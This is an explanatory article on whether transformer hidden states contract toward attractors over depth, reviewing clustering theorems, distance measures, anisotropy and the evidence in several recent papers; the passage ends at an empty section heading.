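# Do hidden states contract toward attractors in the late layers of transformers?

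## What it would mean for hidden states to contract

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. To do this, it keeps a vector for each token position and updates that vector in a series of layers. A position's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers.

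Several research groups report that hidden states draw together as they pass through the layers. They find that prompts leading to the same output end in the same region, and that states that start close together move closer, as do a state and a copy that an experimenter has perturbed. Some of these groups describe the pattern using the term "attractor", which has an exact meaning in dynamical systems theory and implies more than most of the measurements can show.

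### The residual stream

A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) stands for the hidden states of all positions after layer l, and f_l for the computation of the next layer. Attention first updates each position using the states at that position and all earlier ones. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then updates each position separately. The residual stream is the running sum of a token's first vector (its embedding) and all these updates. A position's trajectory is the sequence of its hidden states, ordered by layer, and its final state is the one after the last layer.

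To turn the final state into a prediction, the model applies the final normalization, which rescales the state to a standard length, and then the unembedding, a large matrix that produces one score (a logit) per vocabulary token. Because the normalization divides out the length, final states of norm 100 and 300 that point the same way give practically the same prediction. Most current models also normalize the input to the attention and the MLP in every layer, but they add the updates to the unnormalized stream, where the vectors can grow.

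### Layers as time steps

The idea of attractors depends on treating the transformer as a dynamical system, as Farid (2026) does in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. The update equation has the same form as one step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation over time. In this interpretation, the layer index is time, the token positions are particles in a space with thousands of dimensions, and attention is the force between them. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, count the attention and MLP updates separately, which gives 64 time steps for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

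In a dynamical system, an attractor is a set of states that the system approaches and then stays near from every starting point in a surrounding region, called its basin. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 3" produces 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on when it starts from 0, and 13, 9.5, 7.75 and so on when it starts from 20. Both sequences approach 6, which the rule leaves unchanged, so 6 is an attractor and the whole number line is its basin. The sequences also contract toward each other, because the gap between them halves at every step, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5. For transformers, "contraction" will mean a decrease in the distance between two hidden states from one layer to the next, with the distance measure always specified.

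If the rule changes from step to step, sequences can contract toward each other without having an attractor. Suppose the added number is 3 at the first step, 50 at the next and −8 after that. The gap between two sequences still halves every time, but no number is left unchanged by every step, so the sequences have nothing to settle on. A transformer's rule also changes from step to step, since every layer has its own weights. A state that layer 20 leaves unchanged may move a long way in layer 21.

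Attractors are defined by long-run behavior, but transformers have only 6 to about 100 layers, according to Farid. Over 32 layers, nobody can distinguish an attractor from a metastable state, which holds trajectories for a long time before releasing them. Farid concludes that attractors and related notions need finite-time versions when depth is treated as time.

Attention makes the update at the last position depend on every earlier position, so the full state of the system is the whole array of hidden states, one row per token. Two prompts with identical hidden states at their last position after layer 10 could separate again in layer 11, because their earlier rows differ. Prompts of different lengths have arrays of different sizes, and ordinary distance is not defined between them. Researchers therefore follow a single position, usually the last, or an average over positions, so their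 plots show only some of the information in the full state.

The low-loss set defined in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) is a workable substitute for the basin. For a given layer and tolerance, it contains every state at that layer from which the remaining layers produce a prediction loss within the tolerance. This definition works at any depth, with different weights in each layer and with the full array as the state. But it doesn't imply a pull, because every network has such a set, including one that drives all neighbouring states apart. Near a successful trajectory, the set is also much thinner in directions that affect the prediction than in those that hardly affect it, so two of its members can lie far apart.

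For these reasons, "attractor-like" is the safer term for behaviour over finitely many layers that resembles the approach to an attractor without meeting the strict definition.

### Three claims under one name

What reports of attractor-like behaviour assert is often a bundle of separate claims. It helps to give them names.

The shared-region claim is that trajectories with the same output approach a common region. Testing it requires different prompts with the same next token, plus prompts with other next tokens for comparison. The results support the claim if distances within each same-output group shrink with depth while the groups remain distinct. They count against it if same-output states stay as far apart as any others, or if all states converge regardless of output.

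Measuring contraction against a comparison group can be misleading. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report convergence "consistent with attractor-like dynamics" in the middle-to-late layers of three small models. Their index is the mean distance from prompts in a category (such as animals) to prompts outside it, minus the mean distance between prompts within the category, with all vectors scaled to unit length. The index rises when the category tightens, but it also rises when the category stays the same size and the outside prompts move away, which is not contraction.

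The local-contraction claim is that any two hidden states that are close after one layer are closer after the next, even if they lead to different outputs. A steady fall in the distance between close states would support the claim, and close states that move apart count against it. For extremely small distances, one can compute a layer's effect directly from its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output.

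A useful model cannot contract all hidden states toward one another. "The capital of Austria is" and "The capital of Australia is" differ in one token but need different answers, so somewhere the layers have to keep them apart or push them further apart. Pandey and colleagues placed ambiguous words in two contexts, such as a river bank and a savings bank. The two hidden states started close together and ended 5.6 times as far apart in GPT-2, 4.9 times in TinyLlama and 5.1 times in Qwen2.5. These figures warrant caution because the caption of the plot showing the effect includes the words "mock data". The paper also reports convergence, which is compatible with this separation because layers can gather prompts that belong together while separating nearby ones that do not. Such a result fits the shared-region claim but is evidence against general local contraction.

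The return claim is that a displaced state goes back to its old path. Testing it requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes a hidden state at some layer, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the result with the undisturbed trajectory at each layer. The claim holds for that displacement if the gap shrinks toward zero, and fails if the gap persists or grows, or if the state ends up on another path. An unchanged next token is only weak evidence of return, because many different final states give the same top token. Fernando and Guitchounts moved hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to points on a grid and found attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers. Pandey and colleagues place their convergence in different layers, which is another sign that the two results concern different things.

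The claims have few logical links. If all neighbours of a trajectory contract toward it strongly enough, a slightly displaced state comes back, so local contraction supports the return claim for small pushes. We can infer little from local contraction about large pushes, which may carry the state out of the neighbourhood. Neither claim determines whether the hidden states of two unrelated prompts with the same next token ever meet.

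### Three ways to measure distance

All of these tests depend on a distance, and papers differ in the one they use. The absolute distance between two hidden states x and y is the ordinary Euclidean length of x − y. The relative distance is the absolute distance divided by the typical norm (length) of the hidden states at that layer. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle θ between them, and it ignores their norms. An identity ties these quantities together:

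‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2‖x‖‖y‖(1 − cos θ)

The first term on the right is the difference in length. The second is the cosine distance multiplied by twice the product of the two norms. When norms grow from layer to layer, so does this multiplier, and the absolute distance can increase even while the angle shrinks.

For example, two hidden states might both have norm 10 early in the network, with an angle of 60 degrees between them. Many layers later, both might have norm 100, with an angle of 12 degrees between them.

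| | Early layer | Later layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of each state | 10 | 100 | ten times larger |
| Angle | 60° | 12° | five times smaller |
| Absolute distance | 10 | 20.9 | doubled |
| Relative distance | 1 | 0.21 | fell by about four fifths |
| Cosine distance | 0.5 | 0.02 | fell by about 96% |

The same pair moved apart in absolute distance and closer together in cosine distance. For the absolute distance to stay at 10 while the norms grew tenfold, the cosine distance would have had to fall a hundredfold, to 0.005, an angle of less than 6 degrees. A paper that reports contraction in cosine distance and one that reports expansion in absolute distance may therefore be describing the same data.

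When two states have equal norms, their relative distance is the square root of twice their cosine distance, so the two measures rise and fall together. This no longer holds when the norms differ. For example, two states that point in the same direction, with norms of 50 and 150, have a cosine distance of 0 and an absolute distance of 100. If the typical norm is 100, their relative distance is 1, as large as that of the early pair in the table.

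The same identity applies to the distance between a state and the final state of its own trajectory. In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) divide this distance by the norm of the final state. If s is the current norm as a fraction of the final norm, and c is the cosine between the two states, the squared distance is s² + 1 − 2sc. If the norm grows so that s always equals 2c, the squared distance stays at exactly 1 while the cosine rises from 0 to one half. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, they found that alignment improved while the distance stayed almost constant.

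The right distance to use depends on the question. Cosine distance comes closest to what matters for the prediction, since the final normalization removes the length. But the textbook notion of contraction is about distances in the state space itself, which for the residual stream corresponds most directly to absolute distance. A fall in relative or cosine distance alone shows that the states have become more alike in proportion to their size, but not that anything pulled them together.

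### Simpler explanations

Three other effects could produce much of the same evidence without attractors. The norms of hidden states may grow with depth, so a constant distance between two states becomes small relative to their norms. Hidden states may also share a common direction (anisotropy), which makes the cosine distance between any two of them small, even when they are unrelated. Finally, training may force the final states of prompts with the same next token to be similar, because the same unembedding must map them all to a high score for that token.

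### Attractors in generated text

A language model also iterates when it generates text. It picks a next token, appends it to the text and runs all its layers again. Attractors of this process differ from attractors over depth, although the literature often uses the same words for both.

The clearest case is the repetition loop, in which a model keeps writing the same phrase. Farid analyses such loops as wells from which the text can escape only by chance. The sampling temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its top-scoring token, acts as noise. At low temperature, the chance of leaving shrinks exponentially with the gap in score between the repeated token and its best competitor. This gap widens as each cycle adds another copy of the phrase to the context, then levels off. In one run of GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.55, the text entered two loops and left each after more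 than a hundred tokens.

The vocabulary of attractors fits text generation better, because the weights are the same at every step and the process can run for thousands of steps. The fit is still imperfect, since the state is the entire text, which grows by a token at each step and never returns to an earlier state. Farid therefore limits statements about loops to the most recent tokens.

Wrong answers are the other common example. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 27 prompts produced both correct and false answers. The hidden states before the first new token were identical across runs, so the split came from the sampled tokens. Akarlar then copied hidden states between runs. A state copied from a false run damaged a correct run in up to 87.5% of trials, whereas the reverse repaired at most 33.3%.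 Akarlar interprets a false answer as an attractor basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks, because Akarlar compares both rates with the 10.4% of runs that came out correct on plain resampling. That baseline is sensible for repairs but wrong for damage, since about nine in ten untouched runs were not correct anyway. The experiment also doesn't test whether two hidden states approach each other between layer 20 and layer 28, because the dynamics it studies are those of one generation step, including the feedback of the sampled token.

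Some researchers switch from one process to the other without saying so. In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) write their equation of motion over layers, in the same form as the residual update, but they look for attractors by clustering the last-layer states of successive generated tokens. Across 1,080 runs the clusters were moderately well separated, with a mean score of 0.517 on a scale from −1 to 1. This result describes how last-layer states group together as the text grows. Even across tokens, a cluster is an attractor only if surrounding states move into it, which would still have to be shown. A model could fall into loops and form such clusters while its layers pushed every pair of neighbouring states apart.

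## What theory proves about clustering in attention layers

Mathematicians have proved that attention gathers tokens into clusters in simplified models of a transformer, and that the clustered state is an attractor in the strict sense. These theorems are about distances between tokens within one prompt, not distances between different prompts, which most claims about trained models involve.

### Particles on a sphere

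Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, place the n tokens of a prompt on the unit sphere in d dimensions and let them move according to

dx_i/dt = P_i ( Σ_j a_ij x_j ), with a_ij = exp(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i·x_k)

Here x_i is the position of token i, and t is depth, modelled as continuous time. All positions have length 1, so x_i·x_j is the cosine of the angle between two tokens. The attention weight a_ij sets how strongly token j affects token i, and β sets how sharply attention concentrates on similar tokens. P_i removes the part of the sum that points along x_i, which keeps the token on the unit sphere.

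A trained attention layer also has three learned matrices. The query and key matrices help determine the attention weights, and the value matrix transforms x_j before the layer adds it. The model sets all three to the identity at every depth. It has no MLP and only one attention head, whereas real layers have several. Every token attends to all the others, including later ones, which GPT-style models don't allow.

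Under these assumptions, if d is at least 3, the tokens converge to a single point as t goes to infinity, for any β and almost every starting arrangement. The exceptions, such as two tokens at exactly opposite poles, have probability zero. If d is at least n and the tokens start at random positions, they converge exponentially fast. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so it would meet this condition on d for prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. The exponential rate also holds for any fixed query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity.

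### Why the tokens attract each other

The proof of the exponential version is short. When d is at least n, random tokens all lie in one hemisphere, so some direction w has a positive cosine with each of them. Let token i be the one farthest from w, with x_i·w = r. Its cosine with w then changes at the rate

Σ_j a_ij [ x_j·w − (x_i·x_j) r ]

Every other token has x_j·w of at least r, and x_i·x_j is at most 1, so each bracket is at least r(1 − x_i·x_j), which is never negative. The outermost token therefore can't move outward, and it moves inward whenever any other token is at a different point. Since r cannot exceed 1, this motion must slow toward zero, which can happen only as all tokens converge to the same point.

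The argument needs positive attention weights and an update made of the other tokens themselves. If the value matrix is minus the identity, the same weights push tokens apart. Attraction is thus a property of the value matrix and not of attention as such. Other results agree:

- In an earlier model with weights fixed over depth, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, showed that the eigenvalues of the value matrix determine what kind of shape the tokens approach.
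- Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, drew the value matrices at random, as developers do before training. Two tokens can then settle at opposite points of the sphere instead of meeting.
- Latifi Jebelli (2026), in *On Transformer Dynamics*, proved that a family of attention-like forces with finitely many parameters can push a token in any direction, even when the token that exerts the force is far away.

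### Clusters that last a long time

A language model would work poorly if its hidden states all ended in a single cluster. The model predicts each next token from the final state at the current position, so if those states were identical, it would make the same prediction after every token of the prompt.

At large β, however, the merger can take an extremely long time. When β is 9, a token's attention weight on a neighbour at a cosine of 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees) is about 3,300 times its weight on a token at a right angle. When β is 1, the ratio is only 2.5. At large β, nearby tokens therefore merge while distant groups barely affect each other.

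*Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tokens that start in several tight groups, far apart compared with their width. Each group contracts until the squared distance between its members is exponentially small in β. The groups then stay in place for a time of at least (ε/n) exp((1 − α)β), where ε measures the width of a group and α is the largest cosine between tokens of different groups, allowing for a small margin around each group. In a simulation of five tokens on a circle with β = 4, two groups had formed by time 9 and lasted until about time 356, which is roughly 3,500 simulation steps of 0.1. Model time has no fixed conversion into layers, but a transformer with 32 layers could easily end while its tokens were still in separate groups.

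The assumption about the starting positions holds with high probability if the tokens come from a suitable mixture of well-separated sources. It rarely holds when many tokens are placed at random on a circle, though simulations show temporary clusters in that case too.

Some variants produce several clusters in other ways. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) studies a limit in which the number of tokens and the dimension grow together. In its model, no token attends to itself, and many clustered arrangements are then true fixed points. Broad attention (small β) still erases the differences between tokens. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) uses a one-dimensional model to explain temporary clusters, comparing a token under changing attention to a ball on a hill whose summit moves.

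ALBERT XLarge v2 is a rough trained counterpart to the particle model. It reuses one set of weights in all its layers, but it includes the MLPs and multiple heads that the theorem omits. Geshkovski and colleagues ran a paragraph from Wikipedia through it and plotted the inner products between all pairs of tokens. More and more of them approached 1 up to layer 24, and running the same layer up to 48 times strengthened the effect. The result comes from one prompt, and a direction shared by all hidden states would produce a similar plot.

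### Rank collapse, skip connections and MLPs

A related result concerns networks without skip connections, which carry the old state forward as the term h(l) in the residual update. Without them, each attention layer replaces a token's state with a weighted average over tokens, transformed by the value matrix. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention Is Not All You Need* that a stack of such layers drives the array of hidden states toward rank one, with identical rows for all tokens. Their bound on the deviation from identical rows is cubed at every layer, up to a factor that depends on the weights. If that factor were 1, a deviation of 0.1 would fall to at most 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two.

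Skip connections let a token's original state bypass the averaging, which prevents collapse for some weights but not others. The particle model has skip connections, since each token moves from its current position instead of jumping to the average, but its tokens still merge because its value matrix is the identity. MLPs can slow collapse by stretching the differences that averaging has reduced.

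### Weights closer to those of trained models

*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) allows more general weights, but still keeps them constant over depth and omits normalization and MLPs. The paper combines the query and key matrices into W and defines A = W(Vᵀ)⁻¹, where V is the value matrix. If A is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, the distance between two tokens, weighted by A, never falls. If A is symmetric with only negative eigenvalues, that distance never rises. The weighted distance equals the absolute distance when A is the identity. If A and W are both symmetric, and A has only negative eigenvalues while W has only positive ones, all tokens shrink to the zero vector.

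If the weights are identity matrices, A is also the identity, and without normalization the absolute distances between tokens never decrease. If normalization keeps the tokens on a sphere, the same weights guarantee that they collapse to one point. Real transformers lie between these cases because they normalize the input to each update but not the residual stream itself, so neither theorem applies to them directly.

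Pham and colleagues also checked the pretrained weights of GPT-2 XL, DistilGPT2 and Llama 2 13B, and found that about half the eigenvalues of the symmetric parts of W and A were positive. Their simulations with random weights suggest that tokens usually diverge in this mixed case, but the distance theorem doesn't cover it. A GPT-2 XL with randomized weights had almost the same percentages of positive eigenvalues, so the check provides little evidence about what training does.

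Pham and colleagues ran a more direct test on 100-token sequences from Wikipedia text. In GPT-2 without its normalization and MLPs, token norms and the distances between tokens grew exponentially with depth, as expected. In the complete GPT-2, both grew in the early layers and then levelled off or fell in the later ones. The theory did not predict this late fall. Because the distances are absolute, they could have fallen partly because the norms did.

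The group then trained small models with weights constrained to make tokens either converge or diverge. On WikiText-103, test perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 33.05 with converging weights, 32.37 without constraints and 32.07 with diverging weights. The differences are small, but they provide no evidence that pulling tokens together helps prediction.

Positional encoding, which represents word order, can also affect whether tokens converge. Absolute encodings add a vector to each token, which only shifts the equations. Rotary encodings, which Llama models use, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In the version that Pham and colleagues analyse, this adds a position-dependent term to W that can break the conditions for convergence. They support this with simulations and with a trained model stripped of normalization and MLPs, in which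 distances grew faster with rotary encoding. They do not prove that rotary encoding always prevents convergence.

These results take the weights as given, while Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, study which weights training would select. They add a trainable MLP to a noisy particle model with fixed attention, and minimize the loss at the last layer plus a penalty on the size of the MLP's weights. Because of this penalty, the best solution barely uses the MLP in the early layers, and attention clusters the tokens. The tokens stay near the clustered state through the middle layers. Near the end, the MLP's effect can exceed that of attention for a short stretch and move the tokens to where the loss is lower.

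The group proved that one step of gradient descent can be enough to cause this late escape, and that optimal weights keep the tokens near the clustered state in the interior layers. The escape may mean that the tokens spread out or that the cluster moves as a whole, since both raise the energy used in the proof. In either case, attention no longer keeps the tokens near the clustered state in the late layers, where they should settle if hidden states contract toward attractors.

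### Attention as a memory lookup

A different route to attractors goes through Hopfield networks, models of memory that turn a damaged cue into a stored pattern by repeating an update. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, studied a version with continuous values. Given stored patterns x_j and a cue ξ, its update is

ξ_new = Σ_j a_j x_j, with a_j = exp(β x_j·ξ) / Σ_k exp(β x_k·ξ)

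This update is the attention formula, with the cue as the query and the patterns as both keys and values. It also lowers an energy, −(1/β) log Σ_j exp(β x_j·ξ) + ½‖ξ‖², whose gradient is ξ minus the weighted average of the patterns. A gradient descent step of size 1 therefore gives ξ_new.

The formulas match exactly, and when the patterns are fixed, repeated updates provably never raise the energy. Such a memory has attractors. Well-separated patterns have fixed points close to them, and patterns that lie close together can share a fixed point near their average.

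A stack of transformer layers is only analogous to repeated lookups in one memory. The stored patterns are representations of the prompt's own tokens, so they differ between prompts and change from layer to layer. Each layer also compares them using different matrices, and adds the result of its lookup to the old state instead of replacing it. The energy of one lookup can therefore fall without any energy falling over the whole stack.

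### Within one prompt and across prompts

The clustering theorems also don't establish the shared-region claim. Attention pulls together tokens that appear in the same sum, but the last tokens of two prompts never appear in the same sum because the model processes each prompt separately.

In the identity-weight model, clustering within prompts doesn't imply convergence across them. The model's equation depends only on the angles between tokens, so rotating all of a prompt's starting positions rotates its entire trajectory. If the rotation turns the prompt's end point by 90 degrees, the original and rotated prompts each collapse to a single point, but their last tokens end at right angles to each other.

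Geshkovski and colleagues show that the distance between two solutions with different starting distributions is at most the starting distance multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time. Because this upper limit grows, it is not evidence that the solutions contract.

Other versions of the model can bring different prompts to the same place for reasons unrelated to the correct next token. If tokens in the identity-weight model attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the first token never moves, the second approaches it, and later ones follow. Two prompts with the same first token would then gather at the same point, however they continued. In the model of Isobe and colleagues with the MLP switched off, the states cluster around two opposite directions that depend only on the attention matrix. If all prompts ended in one of two places regardless of the correct next token,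 this would count against the shared-region claim.

A theorem supporting that claim would have to compare the last positions of two prompts, possibly of different lengths, as they pass through the same layers. It would have to show that these positions approach each other when the prompts have the same next token and stay apart otherwise, within the depth of a real model and with different weights in each layer. The weights would also have to come from training on many prompts, whereas Isobe and colleagues optimize theirs for a single starting distribution of tokens. They mention that adding labels to the distribution could extend the model to next-token prediction, but they leave that case open.

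## Distances between prompts with related meaning

The clustering theorems do not compare different prompts, so evidence about distances between prompts has to come from measurements on trained models. Several groups have measured prompts that share a topic, such as animals or a fictional world. Their results suggest that models sort prompts by topic in the middle or late layers. It is much less clear whether prompts on one topic move closer together, because the usual measures can rise for other reasons.

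### The convergence index

Pandey and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small (12 layers), TinyLlama (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) on 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens. Thirty of these prompts test convergence, with ten each about animals, vehicles and emotions. The others cover changes of wording, analogies, multi-step reasoning and ambiguous words. To compare whole prompts, the group averaged the hidden states of a prompt's tokens at each layer (mean pooling) and scaled the result to length 1. The convergence index is the mean distance to prompts outside a category minus the mean distance within it. Distances between vectors of length 1 range from 0 to 2, and two vectors at a right angle are 1.41 apart.

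The index is near zero in the early layers and rises sharply from about the middle of each network. It peaks at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. When the group shuffled the category labels, the peaks were only 0.02 to 0.03. If the numbers are sound, the models group these prompts by category, and growing norms can't explain the grouping because every pooled vector has the same length.

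### What a rising index leaves open

The index can rise even while both distances grow. Suppose the mean distance within categories goes from 0.4 to 0.8, and the mean distance between them goes from 0.4 to 1.3. The index rises from 0 to 0.5, close to the Qwen2.5 peak, even though the mean distance within categories has doubled. Separate curves for the two distances would show whether this happened, but Pandey and colleagues plot only the difference.

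The group shows a plot in which the animal prompts start scattered and end close together. Its axes come from a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The group fitted the PCA to the states at layer 0 and used the same axes for every later layer. If later layers encode the differences between animals in other directions, the plot omits those differences and the points look closer than they are. The group stresses that none of its numbers depend on the plot.

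The controls are also weaker than they look. Shuffled labels show that the grouping follows the categories, but they give an index near zero at every layer, regardless of what else changes with depth. Another control shuffles the order of the layers, which would remove the trend from any curve that rises with depth. The most informative control is an untrained network with the same architecture, because prompts about animals may share words, and averages that contain the same token vectors are similar even with random weights. The abstract states that all effects vanish in the untrained network, but the results section reports that network's values only for trajectory curvature and adjacent-layer similarity, not for the convergence index.

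The sample is also small. The 135 pairs within categories and 300 pairs between categories all come from the same 30 prompts, so a sentence pattern shared by the ten animal prompts would affect all 45 pairs in that category.

The figures for ambiguous words in two contexts are another reason to repeat the experiment independently. The reported increase in GPT-2 is 5.6-fold, but the distances behind it, 0.11 and 0.67, differ by a factor of 6.1. The caption that mentions mock data gives distances of 0.103 and 0.666 and a factor of 6.5. The ratios for the other two models are also hard to interpret. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 don't add position to the token embedding, so the word "bank" has the same vector at layer 0 in both sentences. If the group measured at that word, the starting distance was zero and the ratio can't be finite. If it averaged over the sentence, the other words already made the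 two states different at layer 0.

Even if done flawlessly, this experiment would not test the shared-region claim, because prompts with related meanings often need different next tokens. Two sentences about animals may continue differently, while "The opposite of hot is" and "In winter the lake feels" can both continue with "cold". The model also predicts the next token from the final state at the last position, not from an average over positions. Mudarisov and colleagues came closer to testing the claim by grouping final states by their top predicted token, and found each group more compact on average than unrelated states.

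### Concept attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) apply the language of dynamical systems more literally, proposing that a model's layers act as an iterated function system, a finite set of maps that each shrink distances. Applying such a system repeatedly takes any starting set toward the same attractor. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 3" is a system with one map, and repeating it takes any starting number toward 6.

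Chytas and Singh's main example uses 28 prompts, seven about each of four fictional worlds. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share few words, but in Llama 3.1 8B the prompts for each world form a separate cluster at layer 24. Chytas and Singh estimate a concept's attractor by averaging the hidden states of its prompts. When they apply the unembedding to the average for *The Lord of the Rings*, the top tokens include "Tolkien" and "Auckland", a city in New Zealand, where the films were made.

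To describe how prompts reach such a cluster, they fit a matrix M and a vector t so that repeating the step x → Mx + t takes the prompts' states at layer 0 close to their states at the chosen layer. They require M to shrink every vector, which guarantees that the map has a fixed point that attracts all starting states. The fit therefore assumes contraction instead of testing it.

Without the requirement, the fit would still not be a good test. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a single affine step can send a few dozen states in general position exactly to any targets. Chytas and Singh also fit a separate map for each concept, while the model applies the same layers to every prompt. An explanation in terms of attractors would require showing how one set of layers produces several basins.

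The visual evidence comes mostly from t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. The sizes of the plotted clusters and the gaps between them reflect the original distances poorly. Chytas and Singh choose the layer that maximizes the distance between the concept averages minus the mean distance of prompts from their own concept's average. This score has the same structure as the convergence index, and it too can rise without any cluster tightening.

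The chosen layers, out of 32, are 16 for arithmetic tasks, 18 for literature, 19 for programming languages, 24 for fictional worlds and 27 for natural languages. Separation is at its maximum in the chosen layer, so it is no higher in any later layer and will usually be lower. If the states had settled into concept attractors, there would be no reason for their separation to fall before the output. Temporary clustering fits this pattern at least as well as concept attractors do.

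The clusters don't always match the concept, either. English sentences from two datasets with different styles formed two clusters, and arithmetic prompts grouped first by number of digits and then by addition or subtraction.

Chytas and Singh also used their averages to make text less toxic. Subtracting the average state for toxic text at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B lowered the toxicity score of rewritten comments from 71.6 to 37.7. Rouge, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, fell from 73.2 to 61.3. Later layers clearly respond to the information in the average, but they would also do so if toxicity were simply a direction in the state space, with nothing pulling states along it.

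### A direction shared by all states

Much of this evidence relies on cosine similarity, which is one minus the cosine distance. Cosine similarity can be high even for unrelated prompts because hidden states tend to share a direction, a property called anisotropy.

A small model shows how. Let the hidden state of prompt i be

x_i = m + z_i

where m is the same for all prompts and z_i is particular to prompt i. Each z_i has length 1 and is at right angles to m and to every other z_j. The prompts then have nothing in common except m. The cosine similarity between two states is ‖m‖²/(‖m‖² + 1), while the absolute distance between them is ‖z_i − z_j‖ = √2, because m cancels.

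| Length of m | Norm of each state | Cosine similarity | Relative distance | Absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.41 |

If m grew this way from layer to layer, a plot of cosine similarity would show unrelated prompts converging strongly, even though no two states had moved closer together in the state space.

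Mean pooling strengthens the effect. As *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) explains, averaging over tokens preserves the shared part and cancels some of the rest. If m has length 1 and the tokens' own parts are independent, the cosine similarity is 0.5 between two single tokens, 0.83 between averages over 5 tokens, and 0.94 between averages over 15. Prompts in the experiment by Pandey and colleagues range from 5 to 15 tokens, so a category could look tighter just because its prompts are longer. Tokens in a real prompt are not independent, which makes the actual effect smaller or at least harder to predict.

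A shared direction affects the convergence index in a less obvious way. Add a third part to each state, of length 1 and at right angles to the rest, which all prompts in a category share. Before scaling, prompts in the same category are always 1.41 apart and prompts in different categories are 2 apart. After scaling to length 1, the distances depend on m:

| Length of m | Distance within a category | Distance between categories | Index |
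|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 |

A strong shared direction lowers the index, so the index rises as that direction weakens. Here the index rises from 0.06 to 0.41, the peak value for GPT-2, although nothing about the categories has changed. Shuffling the labels would give an index near zero in every row, so that control would not reveal the problem.

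It is an open question whether the shared part fades in the three models, but it could well be strong at the start. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) compared various models' input embeddings, which no layer has acted on yet, and found that most pairs of tokens have a positive cosine similarity in almost all of the models.

### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

Researchers knew of the problem before transformers were common. According to the history in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that word embeddings share a mean direction and a few other dominant directions, which encode word frequency more than meaning. In 2019, Ethayarajh extended the finding to the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. These states lie in a narrow cone, and two chosen at random often have a cosine similarity above 0.5. Since ELMo is a recurrent network, attention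 can't be the only cause. *Shrink the longest* (2025) reports that the anisotropy increases with the number of layers, which would make it look like convergence over depth.

Later work found that anisotropy varies enormously between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six recent ones and found GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that training pushes the vectors of rare tokens away from most hidden states, because those tokens almost never come next. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) tested a related idea, that letting tokens attend in both directions would reduce anisotropy, and found that it increased anisotropy in a small Llama model.

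A few coordinates may also produce the narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), cited in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025), found that a few dominant dimensions can distort similarities across a whole space. In GPT-2 Small, a hidden state has 768 coordinates. Suppose 767 of them are randomly +1 or −1, and the other is 50 in every prompt. Two unrelated states then have a cosine similarity of about 0.77, all of it due to that one coordinate. A plot of cosine similarity across layers would mainly track that coordinate.

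*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a language model that stores its context in a running state instead of using attention. The running states for ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999, but the model's pooled token outputs differed clearly between the sentences. Near-perfect similarity in one set of vectors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model processes the inputs alike.

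### Corrections and what they distort

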